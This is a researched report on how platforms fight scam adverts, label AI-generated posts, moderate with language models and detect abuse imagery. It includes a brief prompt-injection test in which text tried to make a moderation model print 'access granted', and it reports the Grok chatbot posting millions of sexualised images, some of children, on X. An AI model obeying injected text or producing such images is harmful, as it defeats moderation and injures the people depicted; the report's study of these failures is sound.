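Taiwan has gone furthest in forcing platforms to verify advertisers. A 2023 law required verification for financial adverts, and the following year regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that the company would have to pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert it ran, and calculated that the total would exceed its profit in Taiwan. Meta then verified the advertisers. Before that, about 18% of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products.

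Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam adverts have since fallen by 96% and impersonation adverts by 94%. Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found a much smaller immediate drop in scam adverts, of up to 29%. The ministry counted two types of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also began scanning Meta's adverts with its own AI system and opened a portal for public complaints. Meta's figure is therefore probably closer to the effect of verification alone. Verified advertisers in Taiwan produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones, which would make them responsible for about a third of the total.

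Singapore has no comparable official figure for scam adverts. Its total scam losses fell in the first half of 2026, but the country has tightened several defences, so the fall can't be credited to verification.

Counts of adverts can also mislead regulators. In 2024 Japanese officials were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its adverts, for scams. Meta staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts until they went four days without finding any. As Stone said, this removed the adverts from the platform as well as from the library. But these were the adverts that regulators were likely to find first, so the search results improved more than users' feeds did.

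National rules also push some of the fraud abroad. When an unverified advertiser can't reach people in Taiwan, Meta's software shows the same adverts more often in the other countries the advertiser selected. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that both the revenue and the harm moved to those countries. The fall in Taiwan therefore overstates the worldwide benefit.

Meta considered verifying all its advertisers. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from advertisers who would drop out. In 2024, 4.8% of revenue was $7.9 billion, slightly more than Meta earned from high-risk scam adverts. Meta decided against it but expanded verification after the Reuters articles. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and The Record reports that Meta is aiming for 90% by the end of 2026. Asked why it was not aiming for 100%, Meta said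 verification works best as one of several measures. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta says the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses.

Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so that 10% would still let unverified advertisers spend about $20 billion a year, nearly three times the $7 billion from high-risk scams in 2024. Whether the target reduces fraud depends on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses, which again requires a risk score and a threshold.

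### Pressure from banks and regulators

Britain has relied more on cooperation than on verification rules. In one advert-screening pilot, shared intelligence raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, but the effect is hard to judge because UK Finance doesn't name the platform or give its starting catch rate. A rise in the catch rate from 20% to 26% would cut the number of fraudulent adverts getting through by 7.5%, while a rise from 60% to 78% would cut it by 45%.

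Information from banks is valuable because it comes from confirmed victims, and a scammer can't remove it by rewriting an advert. Which?'s *Meta and UK banks share data to combat scams* reports that 185 web addresses shared by banks through a scheme called FIRE helped Meta remove around 20,000 scammers' accounts. That is more than 100 accounts per address, which suggests that scammers replace accounts much more readily than the websites behind them. As with reports of mule accounts, though, the warning usually comes only after somebody has paid.

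The government's 2026 fraud strategy would shift more responsibility for stopping scams to technology and telecoms companies, but The Record reports that critics say it creates no substantial obligations for these companies.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It said that millions of scam adverts had produced billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had not properly examined known tactics such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. Meta had identified scam advertising in each of its first four annual risk assessments, and the risk had hardly changed. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its human reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks.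 ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams.

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and wrote in November 2024 that the income from high-risk scam adverts almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. A fine near the maximum would exceed a year of that income and give Meta a financial reason to ban advertisers at a lower score.

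## Labelling and moderating synthetic posts on social platforms

Anyone can post for free, so a social network knows even less about most of its users than about its advertisers. It has to decide whether to tell viewers that a model made a post and, separately, whether the post breaks its rules. YouTube removes harmful AI-generated videos even when the uploader has disclosed that they are synthetic, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies.

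### How a platform learns that a post is synthetic

Platforms can ask uploaders to disclose synthetic posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required creators to disclose realistic generated video, though Instagram's requirement left out still images. X only gave creators the option to disclose. Creators had added about 40% of the AI labels that the researchers found on Instagram and TikTok, so many people do disclose their use of AI. But somebody passing off an invented bombing as news has no reason to, and few platforms do more than add the missing label when they notice. Honest creators may hesitate too, because some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the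 video can earn money.

The tool that generates a file can also add a provenance label, which is either a mark in the file or an attached record of how it was made. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. The generator writes a short record identifying the tool and stating that AI made the file, ties the record to the file's contents and signs it cryptographically. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

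The signature protects the record only while the record stays attached to the file. Deleting it leaves an ordinary-looking file, and a screenshot doesn't include the record. Platforms often delete it when they process an upload. A social network can't accept only signed files, because most genuine photographs have no signature.

Platforms may not read a record even when it is intact. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, describes which formats AI companies wrote and which ones platforms read in March 2026. Meta's image generator wrote a simple metadata tag, which Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google wrote C2PA records, which LinkedIn read but Instagram apparently didn't. Pinterest looked for both formats, but could interpret only the simpler version of C2PA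 that OpenAI used.

An invisible watermark is harder to remove than metadata. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in the image or video itself, where software can look for it after the metadata is gone. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original marks had disappeared, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their own. A watermark works only if the generator adds one, and in 2025 the version of OpenAI's Sora video generator for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

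Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required companies that make AI generators to offer the public a way to recognise their output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on 13 companies that the publication checked with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

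If an image carries no disclosure or mark, the platform has to infer from the picture itself that a model made it. Hash matching, which recognises copies of known files, doesn't help with a new image. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that the detectors it tested were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and that most missed AI edits to real photographs. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs connected with the war between the United States and Iran through five detectors. One called six of them fake, another three and another one, and the other two made no errors. With only 15 photographs, a detector that made no errors could still have a false positive rate of up to 18%.

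Because most posts are genuine, even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly label some people's own work as AI-generated. Creators have complained about such errors, and YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes some who pride themselves on avoiding AI but have had their work labelled.

YouTube began labelling videos based on its own detection signals in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), creators can change a label themselves if they think it is wrong, but labels are permanent on videos that were made with YouTube's own AI tools or have C2PA data showing that they are fully generated. Letting creators change labels protects honest ones from detector errors, but dishonest ones can presumably remove correct labels just as easily.

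### What the audits found

The simplest audit is to post files known to be synthetic and count how many get labelled. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. All eight stripped the credentials.

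Indicator, which investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in its first audit, in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a third test in September 2026 with 17 files from ten tools. They uploaded each file to every platform that accepted its format, 59 uploads in all, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

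| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram almost certainly did improve, although the two tests used different files. In September it labelled all five files that came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. The new laws took effect between the two tests, but they may not be the cause, because they mainly apply to companies that make generators.

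The remaining gaps look haphazard. TikTok labelled neither OpenAI file. YouTube missed OpenAI's video even though it had C2PA data and a watermark, and YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. Yet in September YouTube labelled a video from Luma, whose files had no machine-readable mark, perhaps because YouTube's new detector picked it up. With one or two files per tool, each of these results could be a quirk of a single upload.

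These tests are easier than real life because the auditors left every mark in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people, using 15 search keywords on sensitive subjects such as war and floods and five on AI. Three of the researchers examined a random 500 by eye. Following the European Commission's guidelines, they counted a post as a deepfake if it was realistic enough to pass as a genuine recording of something that could exist.

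Of the 400 posts from the sensitive searches, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Among all the deepfakes for which the researchers had view counts, the median was 160,000 views. The researchers probably missed the best fakes, since five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried the platform's own AI label.

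Platforms labelled 61% of test uploads and 33% of sensitive deepfakes, which gives a rough idea of how many deepfakes lack usable marks. If platforms labelled posts only by reading marks, and read them as well as they did in the upload test, about half of these deepfakes must have arrived without a usable mark (1 − 0.33 / 0.61). Even if platforms read every surviving mark, that half would remain unlabelled. Some of the 14 labels may have come from the creators, in which case even fewer marks survived.

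*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the research group AI Forensics, found more labels on TikTok than on Instagram. It examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and about half of those disclosed it, counting hashtags in the caption. Instagram's results contained only 13 such posts, three of them labelled. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content had posted over 80% of the AI material in the TikTok results. These accounts can publish many cheap videos in the hope that a few become popular and earn money. A platform can check for this pattern of behaviour without deciding whether any single video is synthetic.

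Users also have to see a label for it to work. In the 2026 sample, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. Partial labelling may also do some harm, since several studies have found that labelling some posts makes people more likely to believe misleading AI posts that have no label.

### Moderation from a written policy

Platforms used to moderate posts by turning each rule into instructions for annotators, having them label thousands of example posts, and training a classifier on the results. Changing a rule meant another round of labelling. A language model can instead judge a post directly from the written policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a version that also gives the model a few examples of posts that break the rule and posts that don't. If scammers find a loophole, staff can add a sentence to the policy and test it within days.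 By contrast, Cloudflare's retrained email filter took about three months to make a noticeable difference.

However, the wording of the policy becomes a source of error. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in phrasing or presentation can reverse decisions on posts that haven't changed. It proposes storing past decisions and judging each new post by a vote among the most similar past cases. Staff then change a rule by relabelling old cases, and no language model has to interpret the policy text.

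OpenAI released a pair of moderation models in October 2025. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger one was right on 46.3% of items in an internal test, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for a model OpenAI uses internally. The test was strict, giving the model several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if every verdict was right. A model that got each of seven policies right 90% of the time would score about 48% (0.9⁷). On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, the larger model's F1 score was 82.9%, whether or not it was judged against one policy at a time.

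OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the models. The models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In one test, the user's message included text meant to make the model print "access granted". The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the models for chatting with the public. But the weakness still matters for moderation, because a moderation model, like an email agent, has to read what scammers write.

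Meta has published the most direct comparison with human moderators. It reported in March 2026 that in early tests its new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes (Meta, 2026). The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose which tests to describe and gave no sample sizes. The effect was smaller in one broader trial, where views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

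An independent test of hate speech detection was much less encouraging. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets drawn from all public posts on Twitter on 21 September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy. The best available classifiers could not catch most of the hateful tweets at any setting without also flagging a great deal of other speech. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful.

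This is largely because hate is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. In a million tweets, it would correctly flag 2,320 and wrongly flag about 19,900, so nearly nine out of ten flags would be mistakes. The same model would look excellent on a test set that was half hateful. The models most often confused hateful tweets with merely rude ones, and they also struggled with people quoting hate to criticise it.

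The classifiers were much better at sorting. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that scored highest, so a person reviewing only those would find hate in roughly one tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI for this sorting and leaving the decisions to people.

Accuracy also varies by language. The models did particularly badly in non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a further gap for people who mix two languages in one sentence or write one in the other's script, because most safety tests contain no such text. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, but it hasn't published error rates for each language.

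Few prices per item are published, so any comparison of human and model review is rough. At the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume for reviewers, a 30-second decision costs about 17 cents. In the phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, a large model screened an email for 0.3 to 0.9 cents, roughly 20 to 55 times less. At that price, checking all 375 million public tweets from the day in the study would still cost between $1.1 million and $3.4 million. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which items its own large model reads.

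Some researchers object to using language models for moderation, however accurate they become. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that communities work out what their rules mean through discussion and appeals, while a model can only draw on the past. The objection is strongest for hate and harassment, where judgments depend heavily on context, and weaker for fake shops.

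### Prevalence since 2022

Meta's reports include prevalence, its estimate of how often users saw material that breaks its rules. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, the figure roughly tripled in a year and a half:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
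| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training changed how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributes none of these changes to generated content. The largest change comes mostly from how Meta measures prevalence, because reviewers label a sample and stricter reviewers find more violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the same thing had happened a year earlier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report on. A comparison with 2022 would therefore mix changes in what people saw with several changes in how Meta counted it.

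The figures for fake accounts are steadier. Meta long estimated that they made up about 5% of Facebook's users, then lowered the estimate, according to Social Media Today. In a filing under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated 4% of daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If those estimates are sound, generated profiles have not overrun Facebook, although the number of fake accounts that Meta removed rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion between the same two quarters.

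The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to file the reasons for each moderation decision in a public database, which should make platforms easier to compare. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only Instagram and X seemed to use the database's tag for synthetic media, and that there was no way to search for labelling decisions. On Instagram, 9.3% of the decisions filed between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content with that tag, and nearly all of those posts were removed or shown to fewer people. The database doesn't record how many synthetic posts Instagram missed, so it can't be used to calculate the share that Instagram caught.

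### Meta's 2025 change

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove fewer posts. It kept its automated searches for illegal material and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but began relying more on user reports for lesser violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence that others needed before removing a post. It also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people it had previously banned.

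Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that within one quarter, Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million and its removals of fake accounts from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. Removals of hateful content were 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the general decline partly to the new policy, though part of the drop in spam could reflect fewer attacks. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly that quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and prevalence in most other areas hardly changed.

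Meta presented the change as a success because its mistakes in the United States halved in that quarter. By the middle of the year they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The digital rights group SMEX argues that this is mostly a by-product of looking for fewer violations, and Meta's own figures give some support to that view. In December 2024 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the worldwide share at just under one in ten on Facebook and up to 13% on Instagram. The accuracy of removals had therefore improved only modestly, so much of the drop in American mistakes probably came from removing less, unless accuracy improved far more there than elsewhere. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to about 8% on Instagram and was still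 about 9% on Facebook.

The clearest effect that Meta credits to language models is a fall of nearly 30% in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta's new measuring tools could account for some of the fall, but better detection is a plausible explanation, since Meta announced no matching change to its rules.

### Whether money or detection is the limit

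Tonneau and colleagues make the best case that platforms could do much more with the technology they have. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online. Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove scams than neutral tweets, after allowing for other differences, and 17 points more likely to remove adult content, but hardly more likely to remove hate. It treated violent threats no differently from milder hate. Elon Musk bought the company during those five months, so the figures partly reflect the new management, but an earlier study found that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets posted in 2020 were gone after a month.

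The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early popularity, and reviewers work down the list. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, the system would have prevented about 25% of users' engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of that revenue. Preventing the same share in German would cost about $21 million a year, against a maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force.

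The labelling audits also suggest that moderation depends on how much priority platforms give it. Instagram went from labelling 14% of test images to 82% of test files within six months, and many of the files already contained the marks it had been missing. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". Banned adverts from Meta's Chinese advertisers increased again after the company disbanded the team that had reduced them.

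The cost argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it relies on the maximum fine rather than the expected one. A company that cares only about money would not spend 1.3% of revenue to avoid a 10% fine unless it thought the chance of being fined was at least 13% a year, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has lagged. Their estimate for all eight languages is 7.9% of revenue, which is not clearly below the British maximum. That estimate covers only hateful text, and platforms must also pay to review images, video, scams and other content. However, the researchers deliberately assumed a slow and expensive review process, so the real cost could be lower.

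Adding reviewers also can't remove the ambiguity in the rules. The people who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately on which were hateful. Reviewers have a similar problem with deepfakes. The three researchers spent a long time on some posts and still missed fakes that a platform had labelled. Platforms can buy software that reads every surviving mark, but it can't restore a mark that the uploader has deleted.

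Meta plans to spend less on outside moderators as its AI systems take over more of the work, but says people will still decide the most serious cases. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest this shift is risky for hate speech, where automated decisions either remove too much legitimate speech or leave most of the hate online. Meta's figures suggest its software already works well enough on nudity to reduce how much of it users see.

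## Generated sexual images and the matching of known files

Platforms have to remove sexual images of children, and of adults who never agreed to them, whether or not a model made the images, so labelling them as generated is not enough. This means platforms don't need to tell synthetic images from genuine ones, but they do need to recognise banned ones. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the main automatic method is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files.

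### How hash matching works

In the United States, the list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that also runs the CyberTipline, the national service for reporting suspected abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes most of the process.

1. Analysts look at a reported file at least three times to confirm that it is illegal.
2. Software turns the file into a hash, a short string of digits that nobody can turn back into the picture.
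3. NCMEC shares the hashes with companies, which never need to hold the images themselves.
4. A company computes the hash of each new upload and looks for it on the list.
5. If it finds a match, it can block the file and report the account. American companies must report suspected abuse material once they know about it.

The simplest hashes recognise only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms resize and recompress pictures all the time, so they also use perceptual hashes, which describe what a picture looks like. A basic version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records, for each square, whether it is lighter or darker than the next. Recompression or a slight crop changes only a few of these answers. The software counts the positions at which two hashes differ and declares a match if the count is at or below a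 threshold:

match if (number of differing bits) ≤ t

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly matches more innocent pictures. Suppose a hash has 64 bits and unrelated pictures agree on each bit half the time. If up to 5 bits may differ, an innocent picture has about a one in 180,000 chance of matching something on a list of 12.1 million hashes, the length of NCMEC's list at the end of 2025. If up to 10 may differ, the chance is about one in nine. Companies generally use longer hashes, which make chance matches much rarer, but real pictures resemble each other more than random patterns do, which makes matches more likely.

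Hash matching works well because people share the same files repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each match also spares an analyst from viewing the file again.

But analysts can list a file only after someone has found it. If people share an image *n* times and analysts add its hash after the *k*th, matching can stop at most a share 1 − *k*/*n* of the copies. For an image shared 1,000 times and listed after the tenth, that is 99%. If the same 1,000 posts consisted of 100 different images shared ten times each, the same delay would let all of them through. Generators therefore weaken hash matching by making new images easy to produce, although software recognises copies of a listed generated image as easily as those of any photograph.

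The other limit is coverage, as only 78 companies had chosen to use NCMEC's list by the end of 2025. More than 2,000 had registered to send reports, though just over 300 sent any that year. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and gets it removed, keeps its own list and added 317,101 images and videos to it in 2025, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

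### Recognising an image nobody has seen

A classifier analyses the picture itself, so it can flag an image the first time it appears. Thorn, a non-profit that receives computing credits from Amazon, makes detection software called Safer. As with hate speech, illegal images are such a tiny share of uploads that most of an accurate classifier's flags would still be wrong. A wrong flag could lead to a police report about someone's family photographs, so a person has to check the flags first.

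Victims can also report images. NCMEC runs a free service called Take It Down, which creates a hash of an explicit picture taken before the person was 18 and passes the hash to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 images and videos. The IWF and the children's helpline Childline run Britain's equivalent, Report Remove. These reports make it possible to match images that no analyst has seen, but the victim has to learn of the image first. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image or video.

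The third defence is at the generator, where a company can refuse requests, check the pictures people upload for editing, check what the model produces before showing it, and remove abuse material from its training data. Hash matching still helps with uploads and training data, since both can contain known files. None of this restrains someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with sentences of up to five years, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The government also plans to let designated bodies test whether models can produce it. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that companies still have no legal duty to test a model before releasing it or to share the results.

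### What the IWF's counts show

In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, the IWF identified 6,310 generated images of child sexual abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The increase over 2024 looks smaller, because the number of still images apparently fell in 2025.

In the IWF's figures for that year, the number of reports containing generated material more than doubled (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). The combined number of images and videos rose by 14% (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026), while videos alone went from almost none to thousands (Irish Examiner, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*). Subtracting the 2024 videos from the 2024 total gives the number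 of images in 2024, assuming the IWF counted both years in the same way.

| IWF measure of generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | about 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

Depending on which figures are used, the problem grew by 154%, grew by 14% or shrank by a third. The figures most likely differ because some offenders moved to video as the tools improved, but a few large finds could also move the totals, since one report can lead to a single image or to hundreds. If the second half of 2026 is like the first, the year will end with nearly three times as many images as 2025 and about 80% more than 2024.

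Generated material still made up only 1% of the 449,298 images and about 5% of the 63,682 videos that the IWF confirmed as abuse material in 2025. These shares could be too low, because IWF analysts used to recognise many generated images by their overly polished look and found in 2025 that this no longer worked.

Reports from children are also rising. Report Remove received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who suspected that an image of them was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). By the end of June, the IWF had confirmed 268 reports involving suspected fakes as abuse material. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the suspected fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Publicity about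 AI may also have made children more likely to report images or to recognise them as fake.

### The American surge that was mostly Amazon

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, the first year it tracked them, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing the police could act on.

In September 2025, NCMEC announced in *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC after Bloomberg journalists found out where the number came from. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had checked the data it was collecting to train its models against a list of known hashes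 and reported every match. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

The confusion began with the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new images made by a model, text requests, and old files found in training data. Amazon had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files probably weren't abuse material. NCMEC learned this only about a week before the Bloomberg article appeared in January 2026. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, calls Amazon "an outlier" that gave almost no information about where the files came from.

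Two companies account for nearly all of that half-year's rise. The New York Times, which had a slightly higher total of 485,000 reports, attributed 380,000 to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI. All other companies and members of the public sent about 30,000 combined, more than four times the 6,835 from a year earlier, so reports also increased elsewhere. OpenAI's 75,000 may partly reflect better detection, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have sent fewer reports.

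NCMEC has since divided up the reports for the full year:

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division | 1.1 million |
| Users submitting an abuse file to an AI tool without a text request | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little detail to say how | 133,000 |
| Users attempting to generate material from an uploaded file and a text request | 30,000 |
| Known material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
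| Users generating or possessing generated material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |

The rows other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000 reports, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves roughly 400,000, and rounding may not explain all of the gap. Without Amazon, reports rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2025, compared with 22-fold in the headline figures. The true multiple could be higher, because some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division sent in 2024 may be included in that year's total of 67,000.

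Only about 7,000 reports concerned users who had made or held generated material. The 175,000 reports that involved a file uploaded to an AI tool matter more for the defences, because a company can check uploads against a hash list. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these files were already on a hash list.

The number of files is a better measure of the material itself. NCMEC's staff identified 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would be only about 1% of the files labelled. Unmarked files slow investigators, who need to know whether a picture shows a child who is in danger now. Generated material also has real victims, and NCMEC knows of more than 275.

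These figures can't show whether the defences have kept pace. Both organisations began monitoring generated material in early 2023, so neither has an earlier baseline. Both count what people find or report, and nobody has an estimate of how much the filters miss.

### Grok

The company that runs an image generator usually doesn't run the platform where the image appears. X is an exception because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts images there publicly in reply to users. One group of companies therefore controlled the model, the account that published its output and the site.

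On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter real photographs, and people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, 11 days after the launch. This reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not block the images. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X added technical limits on edits that undress people.

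Outside researchers could measure the output because Grok had posted it publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days and used software to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

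The sample was large enough to make the estimate of 3 million fairly precise. The estimate of 23,338 images of children is less precise, since it implies only about 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes by the classifying software.

CCDH also used a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't say how many people had consented. The 3 million is therefore an upper estimate of the non-consensual images, and an unknown number of the 23,338 images of children would not meet the legal definition of abuse material. With those caveats, one chatbot appears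 to have posted more sexualised images of children in 11 days than the 8,029 generated images and videos that IWF analysts confirmed in the whole of 2025.

Hash matching could have stopped almost none of these images, since each was new and Grok itself was the first to post it. The defence that worked was a block at the generator, which came only after more than two weeks of public complaint. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok.

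The block was also incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported on 22 January that the separate Grok app could still undress real people in pictures. After the new limits, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. The sampling period ended before the technical limits began, so CCDH's figures don't measure how far those limits reduced the output.

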